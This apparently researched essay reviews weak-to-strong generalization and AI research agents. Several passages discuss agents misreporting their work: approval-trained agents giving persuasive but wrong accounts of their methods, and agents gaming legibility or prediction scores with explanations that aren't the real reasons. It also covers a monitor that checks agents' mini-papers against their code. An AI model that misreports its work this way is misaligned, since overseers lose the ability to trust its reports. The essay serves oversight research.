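Weak-to-strong research is meant to help with tasks that nobody can grade, where there will be no PGR to maximize. Bowkis and colleagues explain that when a method trains on an easier task and relies on the result carrying over to a harder one, nobody can measure whether it carries over without grading the harder task. They propose either understanding generalization well enough to predict it or finding a way to evaluate the harder task, perhaps with scalable oversight. The second option is close to circular for a weak-to-strong method, which was itself supposed to provide the oversight.

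More successful transfer tests would help, but less than if their errors were independent. Suppose a method passes ten tests, each with a 10% chance of being misleading. If those chances were independent, all ten would mislead about once in ten billion cases. But every test uses a task that people can grade. If there is a 10% chance that success on such tasks is no evidence of success on tasks beyond human ability, there is at least a 10% chance that all ten tests are misleading. Bowkis and colleagues call this correlated uncertainty and argue that misjudging it could make a safety assessment badly overconfident, even if every study in it is correct.

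An explanation gives a reason to expect the method to work on the harder task, but it can also be wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the aether, an idea that physics abandoned after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues add that training agents on human approval favours errors that reviewers don't notice, so an agent's account of its own method may be especially persuasive where it is wrong. The best time to test an explanation is therefore while gold labels are still available.

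### Two failures that a cheap check might have predicted

Two of the transfer failures in April have fairly specific explanations. The method that failed on coding relied on the student's zero-shot predictions. The posterior method gained almost nothing on Claude Sonnet 4, whose preferences between replies were weak.

The first failure was visible before anyone tried the transfer. The team's zero-shot baseline had already shown that the student's predictions were much weaker on coding than on math. Someone without gold labels could make a rougher estimate from how often the student and the weak supervisor agree. If their mistakes are independent, the student's accuracy is

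student accuracy = (agreement + supervisor accuracy − 1) / (2 × supervisor accuracy − 1)

For example, suppose a supervisor is 65% accurate on similar questions that it did not train on. If the untrained student agrees with it on 59% of new examples, the student's accuracy is about 80%. If they agree on only 51.5%, it is about 55%, barely better than guessing. With 2,000 examples, the standard error on this estimate is about 4 points. Shared mistakes would raise the agreement and inflate the estimate, so a low estimate is more trustworthy than a high one.

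For the posterior method, an experimenter could calculate the new labels and count how many change before training anything. In the simplest version, where the supervisor is equally accurate whichever reply is better, a label changes only if the strong model's probability for the other reply is higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time and the strong model gives the other reply 55%, the posterior for that reply is 0.34, compared with 0.30 from the weak label alone, so the student would train on nearly the same labels as before.

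The count also limits how much the method can improve the labels. If only 2% of them change, their accuracy can't rise by more than 2 points. Softer labels could still help the student in other ways, but someone who had seen the weak preferences would have expected a small gain.

However, these checks were chosen in hindsight, after the failures had shown what to look for. Beforehand, an experimenter could have checked many quantities, including how stable the preferences are across prompts and how well calibrated they are. If she ran five independent checks, each with a 20% chance of a false alarm, 67% of the transfers that would have worked would trigger at least one false alarm. The experimenter would need to set the thresholds in advance and count false alarms as well as correct warnings, and five published transfer results are too few for that.

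Even in hindsight, the explanation suggests letting the model reason before it chooses a reply, so that it might show clearer preferences. The score alone would have suggested only that the method had failed.

### What theory explains so far

Burns and colleagues gave two informal reasons why a student can beat its supervisor. The student may find the supervisor's mistakes hard to imitate, and pretraining may have made the intended task *salient*, meaning easy enough to pick out that even poor labels can identify it. Later work has formalized parts of both ideas.

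Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, summarize a 2024 result by Charikar and colleagues about the first idea. For regression with squared error, a student's gain over its supervisor correlates with how much it still disagrees with the weak labels after training on them. The simplest case needs only geometry. Suppose the student can represent the true answers, any mixture of two sets of answers it can give is also one it can give, and training finds the set closest to the weak labels. Then

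student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement

where all three are average squared differences. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

This is attractive because measuring disagreement requires no gold labels. But fine-tuning a language model does not meet the conditions, and a student can also disagree with its supervisor because the student is worse. The SEAM student that Le and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3 scored almost 16 points below its supervisor, so the two must have disagreed on at least that share of the test pairs. Disagreement is therefore evidence of a gain only if there is another reason to think the student is right when they disagree.

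Oh and colleagues analyse how a strong model learns to correct the labels a weak model gives it, using artificial images made of easy signals, hard signals and noise. The weak model is a linear network, which can only guess on images that contain hard signals alone, however long it trains. The strong model has two layers and could classify every image correctly. They prove that, with plenty of data, the strong model can reach almost zero error on new images while still disagreeing with some of the weak labels. This requires enough images that contain both easy and hard signals, which matches the overlap condition that Shin and colleagues had proposed. In their experiments, the strong model's gain disappeared when training continued until it fitted every weak label. Burns and colleagues had seen the same decline in real models.

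Pretraining is the subject of Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In their simplified setting, a strong model that starts from random weights fails to learn a hard task even from gold labels. If pretraining has placed it close enough to the right solution, training on weak labels pulls it closer, but only up to a limit. Their bound on the remaining squared distance includes the term

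2φ² / μ²

where φ is the largest bias that the supervisor adds to the training signal and μ measures how strongly the correct solution attracts the student. Halving the bias cuts this term to a quarter, while further training on the same labels leaves it unchanged.

They tested the idea on 154 saved checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B, using one-billion-parameter supervisors from the same families. On chat preferences, students from the earliest checkpoints, including roughly the first 15 for Pythia, failed to beat their supervisors. Students from later checkpoints did steadily better, until the gains levelled off.

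They also measured how well a linear classifier could do the task using each checkpoint's activations. This predicted weak-to-strong performance better than the checkpoint's pretraining loss did. For Pythia on a harmlessness dataset, it accounted for about 90% of the variation between checkpoints. Part of this relationship follows from the setup, because the students were themselves linear classifiers on top of a frozen model. The language-model tests also covered only preference data. It would be more useful to know whether the same measurement predicts which tasks a method will work on for a fixed student.

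None of this theory can yet predict which of the agents' methods will transfer, but it suggests what to measure. An experimenter can train a linear classifier on the student's activations, using the questions with gold labels, to see whether the new task is easy to read from them. She can also track how the student's disagreement with its supervisor changes during training.

### Testing an explanation

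An ablation removes one part of a method and measures the change in score. Wen and colleagues say their agents usually ran extensive ablations during the search, and they think this had already removed most of the useless parts. But those ablations used the chat score that guided the search, so they show which parts helped on that data but don't establish which will help elsewhere.

Removing one part at a time can also mislead when two parts do the same job. Here is an invented example:

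| Version | PGR |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.80 |
| Without filtering | 0.78 |
| Without refinement | 0.77 |
| Without either | 0.35 |

Each part seems to add only 0.02 or 0.03, although together they add 0.45. Testing every combination would reveal this, but a method with five parts has 32 combinations. Some of these need no extra training. In the agents' best published method, the refinement comes after ordinary fine-tuning and the averaging comes at the end, so an experimenter can score the same student before and after each step. Even with 4,000 test questions, though, a part that adds 0.05 will usually be hard to distinguish from noise.

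Testing a step directly is often quicker than waiting for its effect on the final score. The overlap method discards half the training examples because their labels are supposedly less useful. An experimenter could apply the same filter to questions that have gold labels and that the supervisor did not train on, then compare the accuracy of the weak labels in the two halves. If the kept half were 72% accurate and the discarded half 58%, the filter would be selecting more accurate labels. If both were 65%, the gain would have to come from something else, such as a mix of examples that suits the student, and a user would have little reason to expect a more accurate filter to help.

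The strongest test of an explanation is to write down a prediction before running a transfer experiment. For the posterior method, the prediction could be that PGR will rise by at least 0.10 on datasets where more than 10% of the labels change, and by less than 0.05 where fewer than 2% do. The experimenter should choose some datasets of each kind, because a prediction that the method always works will look good whenever most transfers succeed. With four datasets of each kind, guessing by coin flip would get all eight right one time in 256. If the prediction is wrong, the explanation is incomplete, even if the method still scores well.

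### Mini-papers written before the results

Before training, each August agent wrote a short paper, which Chen and colleagues call a "mini-paper". It gave the method's motivation, training objective, data and settings, discussed related work with at least five references, and declared any outside models or benchmark data. The system then froze the text and published it unchanged beside the result, so the agent could not invent a new rationale once it knew the score. A second monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper omitted a detail needed to repeat the run.

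For deception, the researchers published the best human proposal alongside the agents' best one. Both start from the observation that Gemma-2-2B, the small model they were meant to fix, often states a fact correctly when asked neutrally but contradicts it under pressure. Both therefore train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives when asked neutrally. The human proposal supports this diagnosis with an earlier experiment, in which copying the model's activations from a neutral prompt into a pressured one raised its resistance to pressure from 49% to 86%.

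The agent's version refines the method by training the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a planted statement is true. The model is trained to correct the false statement and accept the true one. According to the mini-paper, this forces the model to respond to the truth of the statement and keeps it from learning to contradict whatever it reads. An experimenter could test this explanation by training without the true statements. If it is right, the model should start contradicting true statements.

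The frozen text doesn't provide this test. It guarantees that the explanation came before the result, but each search produced roughly 160 mini-papers, and the winner was chosen for its score. Even if all 160 explanations were wrong, one would still top the leaderboard. The agents also read earlier scores before writing, so each new explanation could fit those results. It would be a small change to add one or two numerical predictions to each mini-paper, such as how much the score will fall without the main component.

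### Whether longer searches produce more complicated methods

Complicated methods are harder to explain because there are more parts to ablate and more assumptions to check. Complexity levelled off partway through the April search but kept rising in all ten August searches. To measure complexity, the April team rated code and counted its lines, while the August team had Claude Sonnet 5 rate each mini-paper from 1 to 100.

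On the August scale, a single standard training step scores 15 or less, two or three combined parts score between 36 and 60, and six or more interacting parts score above 80. The patterns may differ partly because of the measures, since a mini-paper has to list every component while a line count can miss a lot of tuning. The August task also encouraged additions, because a method had to improve several benchmarks without clearly damaging the model's general capability. Of the 1,601 methods, 63% added a component to keep the model close to its original behaviour.

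More complex methods did not clearly score higher. For seven of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues also found almost no relationship between the size of a method's training set and its score. Both results are observational, so they don't show what would happen if someone simplified a particular winning method. A useful experiment would be to remove parts from such a method until its score fell, then test the full and simplified versions on new data.

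### How well agents judge their own research

Agents could run these checks themselves, but studies outside Anthropic suggest that they are better at carrying out experiments than at deciding what the results mean. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate computing budget for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

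The agents did all the engineering and ran hundreds of experiments. Their initial hypotheses resembled the original authors', but the agents dropped these hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried several ways to detect that data had changed and, when they failed, concluded that no such method could work. The reviewer called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". An agent that reasons this way about an ablation could easily decide that a component is useless because one small test showed no effect.

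Over repeated rounds, the agents' own AI reviewer raised many of the same objections as the human experts and never accepted the papers. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They were honest about negative results, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to game the evaluation. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in similar ways.

The study was small, its reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and several of its lead researchers already doubted that AI would soon automate its own development. The agents also had to write a paper whatever they found, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results. The researchers plan to repeat the experiment with newer models. The contrast with the April search is still striking, because both used capable agents from the same company, but only the April agents had a score they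 could use to decide whether to keep going.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared methods designed by agents with methods that people had already published in a second study, *When AI Designs AI*. They tested six agents on six machine-learning tasks, with and without a prepared set of human papers and code. For each task, they divided methods into modules and recorded the choices that human researchers had made for each one. They measured the distance between two methods as the number of modules in which they differed.

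Of the agents' methods, 45.3% made the same choices as an existing human method in every module, and another 28.4% differed in only one. Only 3.2% did not fit the human-derived modules at all. Agents matched or beat the best human result in 10 of the 72 combinations of agent, task and reference material, and in all ten the method that did so averaged several predictions. Agents opened only 5.4% of the papers they received.

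The comparison is less precise than the figures make it look, because a new choice within an existing module still counted as fitting the human design. Each agent could also submit at most ten solutions in 24 hours, far fewer than in April. But the finding is consistent with the April methods, which are mostly made of parts that have precedents. This makes the methods easier to explain, since researchers have already studied parts such as consistency probes and evolution strategies separately. Those separate studies don't explain how the parts work together, which is usually what is new.

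### Methods that people may not be able to check

Wen and colleagues can still understand the methods their agents find, and understanding and verifying them took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect the methods to become harder to understand and verify if agents are rewarded only for results, and suggest training agents to make their work legible. Bowkis and colleagues warn that solutions for very capable systems may depend on concepts that people cannot follow. In that case, rewarding legibility could lead agents to give simple explanations that aren't the real reasons their methods work.

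One way to reduce that risk is to reward an explanation for what it helps a reader predict. Bowkis and colleagues propose something similar for large bodies of research, where an agent would write a few new studies and be scored on how well another agent could use them to predict the conclusions of the rest. To adapt this to a single method, an experimenter could give its explanation to a person or model who had not seen the results, and ask for predictions about ablations and transfer tests whose outcomes she already knew. As a control, she would ask someone without the explanation to predict the outcomes of the same tests.

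The difference between the two readers' accuracy would be a score that an agent could not raise just by sounding convincing. An agent could still game it, for example by listing the expected results without explaining them, so the experimenter should choose the tests after the agent has finished writing. She would also have to run them on tasks with gold labels.
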